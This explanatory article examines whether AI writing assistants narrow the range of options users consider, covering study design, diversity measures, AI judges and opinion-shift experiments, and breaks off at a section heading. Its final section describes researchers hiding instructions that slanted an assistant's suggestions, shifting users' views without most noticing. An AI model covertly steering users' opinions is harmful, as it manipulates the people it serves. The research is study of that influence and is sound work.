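# Whether AI writing assistants narrow the range of options their users consider

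## What it means for an assistant to narrow someone's options

An AI writing assistant is software that uses a language model to complete, rewrite, draft or discuss a person's text. Email programs and word processors include them, and chat services such as ChatGPT do the same work in conversation. Experiments have shown that people who write with an assistant shift towards the opinions it suggests. Assistants might also affect which options people think of in the first place, such as the policies a voter could back or the jobs a graduate could apply for.

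Suppose a tenant whose rent has gone up by a fifth is writing to the city council. She has one remedy in mind, a cap on rent increases. Given ten minutes to herself, she would remember two more, a tax on empty flats and a licensing scheme for landlords. Those three remedies would then be her *option set*, the alternatives a person has in mind when forming a view or deciding. But when she types "The council should" and pauses, her word processor suggests "speed up permits for new affordable homes" in grey text after the cursor. A continuation like this, which the writer can accept, edit or ignore, is an *inline suggestion*. She likes it, writes two paragraphs about permits and one about the cap, and sends the letter without considering the tax or the licensing scheme.

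An assistant narrows a writer's options when she ends up with fewer than she would have thought of unaided. For example, she might start with one option and finish with two, when she would have reached three on her own. Comparing only her options before and after would give the opposite answer, that the assistant had widened her view.

### Where an assistant comes in

How much an assistant can affect the options a writer considers depends largely on when it enters the work. Inline suggestions, which appear at the cursor, enter early. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) calls them the most common way that AI suggestions get into writing today. On the platform used in that study, a suggestion typically appeared after a two-second pause in typing, when the tenant would still be searching her memory.

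People use a rewriting tool after they have decided what to say. If the tenant drafts her whole letter and the tool cuts the paragraph on licences, she has still thought of licences. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) reports an experiment in which native and non-native English speakers wrote metaphors unaided, with ideas from an AI, or with an AI refining their own ideas. The AI's ideas made the pool of metaphors less diverse, while refinement preserved its diversity. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026), a study of AI-built websites, draws the same distinction from earlier research. Refinement preserves diversity because people have done the thinking before they use the AI. That should also be true of letters about housing policy, though they are quite different from metaphors and websites.

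People can turn to a chat assistant at any point, including before they have thought of any options themselves. A tenant who asks what a council can do about rents might get a list of six measures, four of them new to her. The assistant's own questions can also affect which options a user considers. Martino Banchio, an economist at Bocconi University, gives the example of someone who asks for a restaurant and has to say whether they want meat or fish, something elegant or informal, and at what price. The user still picks the restaurant, but the questions have already divided up the possibilities. If the assistant asks the tenant whether she wants help paying rent or more homes in her area, neither answer covers landlord licensing.

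An agent goes further by choosing for the user. In *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026) distinguish *assistance*, in which software draws up a shortlist and the shopper picks from it, from *delegation*, in which software picks the product and the shopper only approves the purchase. A tenant who tells an agent to write to the council about her rent sees one finished letter without comparing remedies, so she may never form a set of options.

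### How the model produces its suggestions

A language model takes the text so far and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Suppose that after "The council should" the model gives "build" a probability of 40%, "cap" 25% and "tax" 3%. A program that always displays the most likely token will show "build" and never "tax", even though the model can produce either. All tenants who type the same letter up to that point will see the same suggestion. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) argue in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* that this kind of prediction favours common patterns and smooths over outliers.

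A *base model* has only learned to predict text. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, as many pages of questions do. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on training methods, states, "A base model does not answer you". *Post-training* turns it into an assistant. Developers train the model to imitate examples of good responses to instructions, then adjust it towards answers people prefer. In many cases, they also reward it on tasks where a program can check the result.

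This later training appears to affect the range of options models offer. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested models on transcripts of behavioural experiments with 208,021 participants. Post-trained models predicted people's responses less well than the base models they came from. The average effect was small, but it grew from one generation of the Qwen models to the next. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) examined which policy options models raised when asked about poverty and homelessness. Large post-trained models mentioned universal basic income more often, and reform of landlordship less often, than smaller base models from the same families. The tenant's licensing scheme resembles the landlordship reforms that the large post-trained models mentioned less often.

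### Opinion, wording and options

Most research on writing assistants concerns opinions or the similarity of texts, both of which differ from the set of options a person considers. An *opinion shift* is a change in which answer a person favours. Suppose the tenant has the cap, the tax and the licence in mind, and the assistant suggests a sentence about how caps discourage builders. She deletes it and sends the letter she had planned. A week later, she tells a pollster that the tax is now her first choice. Her opinion has changed, but she still has the same three options in mind, and the assistant did not affect her wording.

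An assistant can also change someone's wording without changing the options they consider. Suppose a tenant writes "my landlord is bleeding us dry" and a rewriting tool changes it to "rising rents place considerable strain on households". The tenant still argues for the same remedies and prefers the same one. If enough tenants use the tool, their letters will become more alike, and a program that compares texts will detect a loss of diversity even though nobody has lost an option. This is why it is useful to separate diversity of language from diversity of perspective and of reasoning, as Sourati and colleagues do.

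The remaining case is the hardest to detect. The assistant suggests "limit annual increases to the rate of inflation", which is roughly what the tenant already thinks. She ignores the text and writes her own sentences, but the suggestion keeps her thinking about caps, and the tax and the licence never occur to her. Because she favours a cap just as she did before, a survey of her opinions would show no effect, and a search of her letter would find none of the assistant's words.

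The letter is only indirect evidence of what she considered. She might have considered the tax but left it out because she thinks the council would never pass it.

### One person's range and a group's

A person's *individual range* is the number of different options that person considers. A group's *collective range* is the number its members consider between them, and it can shrink while individual ranges grow. Suppose a council asks a hundred tenants how to fix a housing problem. Each thinks of two remedies, mostly from experience, such as living beside an empty block, going through an eviction, or laying bricks and learning how long permits take. Together they might think of thirty. If they all ask the same chat assistant, get the same list of six, and use it instead of adding it to their own ideas, each tenant's individual range triples, but the collective range falls from thirty to six.

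In *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, Fleder and Hosanagar (2009) used models and simulations to study recommender systems, which suggest products based on other customers' purchases and ratings. They found that these systems can help individual customers discover many new products while reducing the total variety of products bought across all customers. Common systems cannot recommend products with little sales history, so they push each customer towards products that are new to that customer but already popular.

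Studies of language models usually make a slightly different comparison. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) collects studies in which people's work got better ratings when they used AI, while the work of the whole group became more alike. These studies compare the quality of each person's work with the variety across the group, and a high rating for one idea doesn't measure how many options the person considered. Sourati and colleagues describe an experiment closer to the tenants' case, in which people using ChatGPT produced more ideas, in more detail, but the ideas were less diverse in meaning. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a toy-design task in which 6% of the ideas produced with ChatGPT were unique, compared with 100% of the ideas people had without it. The review presents toy design as the extreme case, so the 6% doesn't indicate the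 usual size of the effect.

### Agenda-setting

The worry that a medium can direct attention without changing minds is older than language models. In 1963 the political scientist Bernard Cohen wrote that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". Weiss (2009), in *Agenda-Setting Theory*, recounts how Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw tested the idea. During the 1968 US presidential campaign they asked 100 uncommitted voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues concerned them most, and measured how much space and time the voters' newspapers, magazines and evening broadcasts gave to each issue. The voters' ranking of the issues matched the media's almost perfectly. They published the result in 1972 and named the effect agenda-setting.

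A correlation doesn't show which way the influence runs. Some critics replied that editors print what audiences already want, and a similar argument could be made about assistants, since the tenant picked the subject herself and developers train assistants towards answers that people like. Cohen's division between what people think and what they think about has not held up well either. According to Weiss, hundreds of studies since the mid-1980s have found that the media influence both.

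McCombs and Shaw also studied a list of issues, whereas an option set is a list of answers to a single issue. The idea can cover both, and Bhat and colleagues have applied it to writing assistants, which they describe as agenda-setting technologies. Peter and colleagues add that social media and search engines had dispersed the mass media's power, and that a few dominant models could concentrate it again. Weiss notes that people who distrust a news outlet are less likely to adopt its agenda. This safeguard may be weaker with writing assistants, because the writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed did not notice the assistant's influence and so had little reason to distrust it.

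### Consideration sets

Economists and marketing researchers use the term *consideration set* for the options a person seriously considers. Hauser and Wernerfelt (1990), in *An Evaluation Cost Model of Consideration Sets*, trace the idea to work by Howard and Sheth in 1969 and describe shopping in two stages, in which people screen the many brands on sale down to a few and then choose among those. Shoppers at the time had more than 30 shampoos to pick from and seriously considered a median of four. In one analysis that Hauser and Wernerfelt cite, people's consideration sets accounted for 78% of the explainable uncertainty about their choices, and their preferences within those sets accounted for the other 22%.

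Hauser and Wernerfelt show that a small set can be perfectly rational. Someone who already considers *n* brands should add another only if

E[max(u₁, …, uₙ₊₁)] − E[max(u₁, …, uₙ)] > dₙ₊₁

where each *u* is how much the person would get out of a brand and *d* is the cost of thinking about one more. Each addition tends to improve the expected best choice by less than the one before, so at some point the extra thought stops being worth it. By this reasoning an assistant ought to widen option sets, because it makes alternatives cheap to find. Guo and colleagues do cite research in which tools that recommend search queries can expand shoppers' consideration sets. The saving, though, covers only the alternatives that the assistant displays. Recalling the tax on empty flats costs the tenant as much effort as ever, and a remedy that cost her nothing is already on the screen.

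Choice theory, the branch of economics that infers preferences from choices, traditionally assumed that people consider every available option. *A Random Attention Model* (2017) describes the alternative, in which people choose the best of the options they consider. On that view, the tenant's letter about caps does not show that she prefers a cap to a licence, because she may not have considered a licence.

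*Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026) applies this to an agent that recommends on someone's behalf. Given a menu S, the agent chooses the option it ranks highest in I(S), its interpretation of the menu, which can omit options that are on the menu and include others that are not. The paper assumes only that if menu T contains menu S, then I(T) contains I(S). This is enough to infer some of the agent's ranking. Suppose the agent picks the licence from a short menu and the cap from a longer menu that contains the short one. The licence was in I(S), so it was also in I(T), and the agent must rank the cap above it. A single recommendation doesn't support this inference, because we can't tell whether the agent rejected an option or overlooked it.

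### When fewer options are no loss

A person can have fewer options and be no worse off. Four shampoos are enough choice for most people, and Guo and colleagues cite a field experiment in which longer lists of recommendations could reduce purchases, partly by discouraging people from starting a search. Some options are also worth removing. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, points out that base models reproduce misinformation and toxic text along with everything else. One purpose of post-training is to remove such text. Similarly, an assistant that steers the tenant away from a measure that only the national parliament could pass saves her a wasted letter. Convergence might also help the tenants as a group, since a council may find it easier to act on a hundred letters about six measures than about thirty.

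An assistant can also leave people worse off without reducing the number of options they have. In the market that Guo and colleagues model, a shopper without AI compares a high-quality product with a low-quality one. The assistant replaces the low-quality product with a middling one that suits the shopper better, so the shopper still has two options, and the high-quality product gets cheaper. Yet some shoppers end up worse off. The high-quality product's price stands out more next to the middling product, so they switch to the middling one and lose more in quality than they save in money.

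The harm depends on which option disappeared and whether the person would have wanted it. If a neighbour mentions landlord licensing to the tenant next week, she has lost little if she doesn't care about it, but the assistant has left her worse off if she wishes she had put it in the letter. Public questions are harder, because one tenant's regret cannot settle what a whole city should have discussed. Peter and colleagues regard the narrowing they measured as a danger, but they reject diversity as a goal in itself. They want no *valuable* topic to disappear, and they acknowledge that this leaves open who decides which topics are valuable.

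## How to measure whether options have been lost

Researchers can't observe the same tenant writing the same letter both with and without an assistant, so they have to compare groups to find out whether using one reduces the options people consider. Some people write with an assistant, others write alone, and afterwards everyone lists the options they considered. Most of these steps have precedents in published studies, but those studies usually measured how similar people's texts were, not how many options the writers had considered.

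### Running the experiment

To detect lost options, a study has to ask a question that allows several answers. "Should the council cap rents?" names one remedy and asks for a yes or no, while "What should the council do about rents?" lets people supply the remedies themselves. The question also has to be one where varied answers are useful. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* that it isn't a problem if a model always names the same country as the largest Spanish-speaking one, whereas someone who asks for advice may want to hear different views. It's better to use several questions, since an assistant might suggest few options on rents but many on buses.

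Studies should randomly assign who gets an assistant, because people who choose to use one may differ from people who don't. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) found that participants with more experience of AI relied more heavily on its suggestions. Observation alone can't separate these people's habits from the tool's effect. Bhat and colleagues, who interviewed writers and analysed the topics in their co-writing logs, acknowledge that their work is not strictly causal.

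The choice of assistant also affects what a study can show. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society, some with an assistant biased for or against it and some alone. With a biased assistant, researchers know which options it favours and can look for the ones it displaces. But they can't separate the effect of the bias from the effect of the assistance unless another group uses an assistant not instructed to take a side. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* has a similar design, with versions of GPT-3.5 that reinforced gender stereotypes, challenged them or did neither. Even an assistant not instructed to take a side isn't fully neutral, because Peter and colleagues found that models favour some policies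 over others without being told to.

A further group should read a fixed list of the remedies the assistant tends to suggest, then write without an assistant. A leaflet listing three remedies might also stop people from thinking of a fourth. If people who read the list lose as many options as people who use the assistant, the cause is seeing the options, and showing them at the cursor makes little difference. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports a similar comparison for opinions, in which biased suggestions had a stronger effect than arguments written in advance, but that result may not carry over to options.

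Participants should have the assistant from the start. Jo and Raghavan gave participants in their story-writing study up to five minutes to brainstorm without AI, to isolate its effect on style and execution. In a study of options, this would remove much of the effect, since participants would already have their options before they used the assistant. Asking them to list their options before they write allows a before-and-after comparison, but it causes the same problem because it makes everyone do the search that the assistant might have replaced.

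Researchers must make sure that participants assigned to write without AI don't use it. Jo and Raghavan's software ran only in full screen and blocked pasting from other windows. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, timed how long their human participants spent on other screens and dropped anyone who exceeded 10% of the session, which cut the sample from 121 to 99. Bots can also pose as participants. Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026), in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, recruited 419 people for a writing experiment but could use the essays of only 247, a loss they attributed largely to bots.

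Dropping people after random assignment can unbalance the groups. For example, Kumar and colleagues required at least 40 words in each essay, and an assistant could help a struggling writer reach a minimum she would have missed alone. Researchers should set these rules in advance and report how many people each group lost.

The software should keep a record while people write. Jo and Raghavan saved each participant's text every five seconds, along with every exchange with the AI. They counted a phrase as the AI's only if it appeared in the AI's output and not in the request that prompted it. The same rule would work for options, so if the tenant typed "licence" before the assistant mentioned licensing, the idea would count as hers.

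After collecting the letters, the researchers take the assistant away and ask everyone in both groups to list every remedy they thought of while writing, including those they rejected or left out. This step distinguishes a study of options from a study of texts, because it can pick up the tax that the tenant considered and dropped. Everyone should get the same time and pay for making the list. A bonus for each extra option would encourage people to invent some on the spot.

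Both groups' lists will be incomplete because they depend on memory. Deng and colleagues describe *part-list cueing*, in which bringing some items to mind makes related ones harder to recall. A tenant who has just spent ten minutes on building permits may forget that she thought of licensing in the first minute. People who wrote alone have the same difficulty recalling options related to whatever they wrote about, so comparing the groups is still informative. Asking people which ideas were their own doesn't help much, because people borrow from examples without knowing it.

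A retest without AI shows whether the loss lasts. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes an experiment with 354 people. One group had a chatbot for 12 fraction problems, then lost it without warning and solved three more alone. The control group solved all 15 alone. *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024) reports that people who had seen strategies from a model kept producing more similar ideas after the help stopped.

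To measure lost options, it would be better to wait about a week and then ask two questions, the original one about rents and a new one on a topic such as bus fares. Kumar and colleagues did something similar in a mathematics experiment, testing people on problems with the same structure as the ones they had practised but different numbers. If the tenant lists the tax and the licence a week later, the assistant only kept her from thinking of them while she wrote. If she also comes up with fewer ideas about bus fares, the assistant may have changed how she searches for options.

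These methods are expensive. *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (2026) notes that each new model or condition needs new data from people, so results apply to one system and arrive after the fact. This is one reason so many studies test models without human participants. Such tests can show what an assistant offers, but not what its users would have thought of without it.

### Sorting answers into distinct options

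The researchers now have several hundred lists. Someone has to extract the options from them and decide which are the same, for example whether "cap rents at inflation" matches "stop landlords putting it up so much".

To measure how many different points each writer makes, researchers should extract every point in the essay rather than a set number. Kumar and colleagues had a model extract three to five key points from each essay. That is reasonable for comparing essays with one another, but not for counting the points in each one, because the limit largely determines the count.

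Whether two answers count as the same option depends on how fine the categories are. A rent cap and a rent freeze could reasonably count as one option or two. Deng and colleagues asked for ideas for fitness products and gave each idea one label for its area of fitness, one for the need it met and one for its physical form. Their scheme has 28 labels and 810 possible combinations, so the same set of ideas can look narrow or varied depending on whether a researcher counts labels or combinations. The safest course is to choose the categories before comparing the groups, report both a coarse count and a fine one, and hide from the coders which group each answer came from.

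For policies, the most useful rule is probably to count two answers as the same option only if they share a mechanism. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) labelled pairs of arguments as equivalent, strongly overlapping, weakly overlapping or different. Their early instructions produced too many weak overlaps between arguments that shared only the broad goal of the debate, so they changed the rule to treat proposals with different central mechanisms as different. Without such a rule, capping rents and building homes might count as partly the same because both are meant to make housing cheaper.

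### Five measures and a worked example

Suppose ten people write to the council without an assistant and each names one housing policy. Three name a rent cap, two name a tax on empty flats, and two name faster building permits. Of the other three, one names a licensing scheme, one names housing vouchers and one names new council homes. Of ten others who write with an assistant, six name faster permits, three name the rent cap and one names vouchers.

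The *plain count* is the number of different options in the group. It falls from six to three. It is easy to understand, but it grows with the number of people, and an option that one person mentioned counts as much as one that six people mentioned.

The *effective number of options* takes account of how evenly people spread across the options. It is the exponential of Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how unpredictable a mix is:

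D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of answers that name option *i*. The unaided shares are 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, which give an entropy of about 1.70 and an effective number of about 5.5. The aided shares, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, give an entropy of about 0.90 and an effective number of about 2.5. In other words, the aided group is about as diverse as a group split evenly between two and a half options.

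Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, borrowed this measure from ecology to compare the claims that language models make. They preferred it to plain entropy because entropy is on a logarithmic scale. If a group goes from six equally common options to three, its entropy falls by only 39%, while its effective number halves, as it should. The drawback is that the measure gives rare options little weight. If only one person in a group of a thousand mentions licensing, the result hardly changes, even if licensing was the idea the council needed.

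*Mean pairwise embedding distance* avoids sorting altogether. An embedding model turns a piece of text into a long list of numbers, which acts as a direction in space, and texts with similar meanings should point in similar directions. The cosine distance between two texts is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. Peter and colleagues averaged it over every pair of keywords that a model produced in response to a prompt:

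σ = (1 / C(K, 2)) Σ d(wᵢ, wⱼ), summed over all pairs i < j

where K is the number of keywords, d is the distance between two of them and C(K, 2) is the number of pairs. They left repeated keywords in, so that repetition would lower the result. If an embedding model gave a distance of exactly 0 to answers with the same policy and 1 to answers with different ones, the average in the rent example would fall from 0.89 to 0.60.

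Real embedding models give values in between, which have no natural unit. Kumar and colleagues found that the key points of people who wrote with one assistant had an average similarity of 0.748, compared with 0.735 for people who wrote alone. The difference was statistically significant, but it's hard to say how many ideas it amounts to.

*Coverage* is the share of a reference list that a person, group or model produces. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar formal definition. In its example, models asked to write about a famous physicist named about 6% of the people on the corresponding Wikipedia page. If the reference list is the unaided tenants' six policies, the aided tenants cover half of it.

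Coverage is the only one of the five measures that shows which options are missing, but its results depend on the list. An aided tenant gets no credit for proposing a workable policy that nobody else thought of. The unaided tenants also automatically score 100% here because they wrote the list. A fairer list would come from a separate group of unaided people or from housing experts.

The *unique rate* is the share of options or arguments in a sample that nobody else in the sample gives. Kim and colleagues calculate it as follows:

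Uₘ = (1/|G|) Σ C(|G|−1−dᵢ, m−1) / C(|G|−1, m−1)

where |G| is the number of arguments in the group, dᵢ is the number of others that match argument *i*, and *m* is the sample size. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The fraction is the probability that, if argument *i* is in a random sample of *m*, none of the other m−1 arguments matches it. The formula averages this over all the arguments.

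For each person in a group of ten, there are C(9, 4) = 126 ways to choose the other four members of a sample of five. Someone who proposes licensing has no match in the group, so her answer is always unique. Someone who proposes the tax has one match, and 70 of the 126 samples leave that match out, so the answer is unique 56% of the time. Someone who proposes the cap has two matches, and 35 of the samples, or 28%, leave out both. Averaged over the ten unaided answers, the unique rate is about 61%. In the aided group, someone who proposes permits has five matches, and only one of the 126 samples leaves out all of them. The aided group's average rate is about 19%.

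The unique rate needs only a yes or no for each pair of answers, whereas counting options requires grouping the answers that match. Grouping is difficult when A matches B and B matches C but A doesn't match C. However, the unique rate doesn't give the number of options. If each of five policies had two supporters, the unique rate for the group of ten would be zero, although the group would have nearly as wide a range as the unaided tenants.

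Now suppose the assistant shows all three policies to every aided tenant, and each of them lists all three. The unaided tenants still list one each.

| Measure | Unaided, one option each | Aided, one option each | Aided, same three options each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options per person | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Plain count for the group | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Effective number | 5.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Mean distance, with an ideal embedding | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
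| Coverage of the unaided list | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Unique rate, samples of five people | 61% | 19% | 0% |

Individual writers now consider three times as many options, but the group as a whole still considers half as many different options as the unaided group, so whether a study finds that options have been lost depends on which of the two it counts.

When people list several options each, researchers should sample people rather than answers. In the example, the aided tenants have now given 30 answers, ten for each policy. Applying the formula to samples of five answers would give a unique rate of 20%, slightly higher than before, because five answers drawn from 30 often include a policy only once. Samples of five people give zero, because no tenant has an option that the others lack.

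Recording the order in which people list their options also helps. Deng and colleagues used each participant's first idea to measure how differently people started, and the rate at which new categories appeared over ten ideas to measure how widely each person then explored. People and GPT-4o explored at almost the same rate, but the first ideas of ten people covered about 14 categories, while those of ten separate GPT-4o sessions covered about 9. A single overall score would not have shown that the difference was in the starting points.

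### How the numbers can mislead

Larger groups produce more different options, so comparing 80 aided writers with 60 unaided ones favors the aided group. The usual solution is to compare samples of equal size, which is the purpose of *m* in the unique rate. Kumar and colleagues drew 15 essays at a time for the same reason.

Even equal samples can mislead, as Wright and colleagues explain. A small sample may find nearly everything that a narrow group has to offer, but it will miss much of what a broad group has. They estimate how complete a sample is with a formula from ecology:

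V = 1 − (f₁/n) × (n−1)f₁ / ((n−1)f₁ + 2f₂)

where *n* is the number of answers, f₁ is the number of options that came up once and f₂ the number that came up twice. Ecologists call V coverage, but it is not the share of a reference list. For the unaided tenants, with three options that came up once and two that came up twice, V is about 74%. This means that an eleventh tenant would have roughly a one in four chance of naming something new. For the aided tenants, naming one policy each, V is 90%. The drop from six options to three therefore probably understates the loss. To correct for this, Wright and colleagues cut every sample down to the completeness of the least complete one before they compare them.

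Similarity scores from embedding models can reflect wording rather than meaning. In an example from Deng and colleagues, two people used different words to suggest eating plenty of fruit, and their ideas had a similarity of only 0.37. A model's ideas for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope scored 0.71, mainly because both descriptions mentioned sensors, tracking and an app. The measured gap between people and the model was two to three times as large with embeddings as with categories.

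The choice of embedding model can determine the result. *emb-diversity* (2026) compared about 800 essays by people with about 800 by language models on the same topics. A model that captures meaning gave average distances of 0.825 for the people's essays and 0.824 for the AI's, while one that captures style gave 0.348 for the people's and 0.089 for the AI's. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) tested 21 embedding-based measures and found that rankings can change even between embedding models meant to capture the same thing. It advises researchers to check that their model responds to the kind of diversity they care about. For rent policies, a simple check is to write the same policy in several styles and several policies in the same style, then see which pairs the model places closer together.

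Irrelevant text can also make a set of answers look more diverse than it is. Base models often wander off the subject, and since irrelevant text is very varied, Peter and colleagues compared only the relevant keywords. Similarly, if a bored participant writes about parking when asked about housing policy, the answer may be counted as a unique policy. Coders should remove such answers without knowing which group they came from. A high unique rate also needs a second measure beside it, because unusual answers are not necessarily the ones people would give. In Kim and colleagues' study, one model asked for diverse answers had a higher unique rate than the human writers but missed nearly half of the writers' main arguments.

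The last problem is that similarity scores for pairs of texts aren't independent. Ten letters by ten people form 45 pairs, and one unusual letter affects nine of them. A standard t-test treats the scores as independent, so it will make the result look more certain than it is. Jo and Raghavan left out one participant at a time, recalculated the average similarity and used the variation between the results to estimate the uncertainty. Kumar and colleagues shuffled whole essays between the groups many times and counted how often the shuffled groups differed as much as the real ones. If people give several answers each, all of a person's answers have to stay together, as they do in *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026).

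Resampling can also produce misleading statistics. Deng and colleagues drew 100 groups of ten from their 99 participants and ran t-tests on the 100 results. The standard error in such a test shrinks as the computer draws more groups, even though the number of participants stays the same, so the very small p-values mean little. Their main finding doesn't depend on those p-values. The human groups covered an average of 26.3 of the 28 categories and the groups of GPT-4o sessions covered 18.8, a gap much larger than the variation of about one category between draws. Resampling with replacement can also put the same person in a sample twice, which inflates the measured similarity between people.

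### How far to trust an AI judge

Three hundred lists of three options contain 900 options, which form more than 400,000 pairs. That is too many for people to compare by hand, so researchers often have a language model decide which options match. They usually check the model by having people judge a sample of the pairs and measuring how often it agrees with them.

*IdeaTaste* (2026), a study of AI research proposals, has a good procedure for checking a judge's answers. Annotators saw the same summaries as the judge and decided whether two ideas were the same without seeing the judge's answer. The researchers also ran the judge five times on the same pairs to see whether its answers were consistent. Other studies that report agreement include *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) and *Reasoning Path Divergence* (2025). In the latter, a judge decided whether two solutions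 to a problem followed the same line of reasoning. In the table below, κ and α measure agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

| Study | What they judged | People with each other | AI judge with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Do two arguments substantially overlap? | 90% (κ = 0.80) | 93% |
| Kim and colleagues | Which of four degrees of overlap do they have? | 72% (κ = 0.61) | 63% and 69% |
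| Jain and colleagues | Are two answers meaningfully different? | 90% (α = 0.67) | Correlation of 0.90 to 0.94 |
| *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* | Quality and diversity of stories | 91.6% | 89.9% |
| *Reasoning Path Divergence* | Do two solutions share a line of reasoning? | Not applicable | 78% |

AI judges do well on coarse questions. Kim and colleagues' judge was about as reliable as a second person at deciding whether two arguments substantially overlapped, but much less reliable at choosing among four degrees of overlap. People also found the finer question harder. In the short-story study, people agreed less about diversity than about quality.

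The instructions given to the judge also matter. Jain and colleagues told their judges which differences count for each type of task, such as different views in answers to requests for advice. The guided judges' ratings had a correlation of 0.90 or more with people's ratings, compared with 0.78 for embeddings and 0.60 for a general classifier without such guidance. On advice and opinions, the category closest to rent policy, all three guided judges agreed with the majority of annotators every time, but the test included only 15 pairs of answers.

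A judge that is 78% accurate can still badly distort a comparison. Of 50 pairs that differed, the judge in *Reasoning Path Divergence* labeled 9 the same, and of 50 pairs that matched, it labeled 13 different. Suppose a judge with these error rates compared the tenants' answers, with one policy per person. The unaided answers form 5 matching pairs and 40 different ones. The judge would wrongly match about 7 of the 40 and wrongly separate about 1 of the 5, so it would report about 11 matches. The aided answers form 18 matching pairs and 27 different ones, and there the errors would nearly cancel out, leaving about 18 matches. The aided group actually has 13 more matching pairs than the unaided group, but the judge would find only about 7 more.

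In that calculation, the judge makes mistakes equally often in both groups, which hides part of the loss. But if an assistant makes the aided tenants' sentences sound alike, a judge may match too many of them and exaggerate the loss. Researchers should therefore check the judge's accuracy separately for aided and unaided answers.

They also need to look for both kinds of error. *Functional Entropy* (2026), a study of computer code, checked whether programs that a judge had grouped together gave the same results when run. The study notes that this catches programs that don't belong in a group, but not equivalent programs that the judge has put in different groups. Similarly, someone who checks each group of rent policies for ones that don't belong will notice a tax among the caps, but not that "cap" and "limit on increases" are in separate groups. Wright and colleagues searched for this second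 kind of error and estimated that about 14% of the claims they checked were missing from a group they belonged to.

Finally, a model used as a judge has to be checked on the task it performs in the study. Kumar and colleagues had two people score 83 essays for quality and found that GPT-5.2's scores agreed well with theirs. This supports their results on quality, but their results on diversity depend on how well another model extracted the key points. Peter and colleagues did check their extraction step. They annotated 195 outputs by hand and found that their model extracted 94% of the keywords.

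### A checklist for reading a study

- What did the researchers vary? Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, had a model rewrite 1,375 finished student essays under three different instructions. No student in the experiment wrote with an assistant, so the results show what rewriting does to essays and not what an assistant does to a writer's search for ideas.
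- Whose range did they count, and of what? The answer could be each person's options, a group's options or a model's output. In the same study, the essays became much more alike in how they held together, losing 70–78% of the variation, while the range of perspectives grew.
- What was the baseline? Wright and colleagues found that newer models were generally more diverse than older ones but that every model was less diverse than a web search. For a claim about lost options, the baseline has to be what people think of without the assistant.
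- Did anyone ask the participants what they had considered? In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (2025), people faced a decision between two options of their own. When an AI-generated version of their future self presented a third, 20.0% chose it, compared with 2.7% of the control group, and the study treats this as evidence that people were considering more options. But someone who chose the third option may have stopped thinking about the other two.

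## What the experiments show about users' opinions

The largest experiments on writing assistants measure users' opinions. They show that an assistant can change what people say they believe, even if they reject every suggestion. Because the researchers assigned the assistants at random, these experiments are also a good place to look for signs that assistants narrow the options users consider.

### Writing with a slanted assistant

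The first large demonstration was *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023). In this experiment, which Waldron reported, 1,506 participants in the United States replied to a Reddit-style post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others saw inline suggestions from GPT-3, an OpenAI model of the time, about a second and a half after they stopped typing.

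The software slanted the assistant by adding a hidden line to each participant's text, instructing the model to explain why social media is good, or why it is bad. When a participant argued strongly for the other side, the model's suggestions did too, so the researchers had the software repeat the instruction just before the writer's last sentence. With both instructions, 86% of the full sentences the model suggested took the intended side. An ordinary assistant has no such instructions and may follow the writer's lead more closely, so the experiment shows what a deliberately slanted assistant can do.

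Independent judges then decided which side each sentence took. People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as people writing alone to argue that it is good for society, and a critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction. Haste explains some of the effect. On a scale from −1 (bad for society) to 1 (good), the assistant moved the posts of people who finished in under 160 seconds by 0.38, and the posts of people who took four to six minutes by 0.20. But few people let the model write for them. Participants with an assistant wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and took 11.5% entirely from the model.

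In a survey after the writing task, 45% of people whose assistant favoured social media said it is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote without an assistant. The shift was about a fifth of a standard deviation in each direction, which psychologists usually call small. Most participants didn't notice the slant. Even among those who disagreed with the assistant, only 30% said its suggestions were unbalanced.

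The experiment covered one topic in one session, although Waldron reports that the team got a similar result with a second topic. It also lacked a proper baseline, because participants reported their earlier opinions only at the end, by which time the assistant had shifted those reports too.

### Shifts without accepting a word

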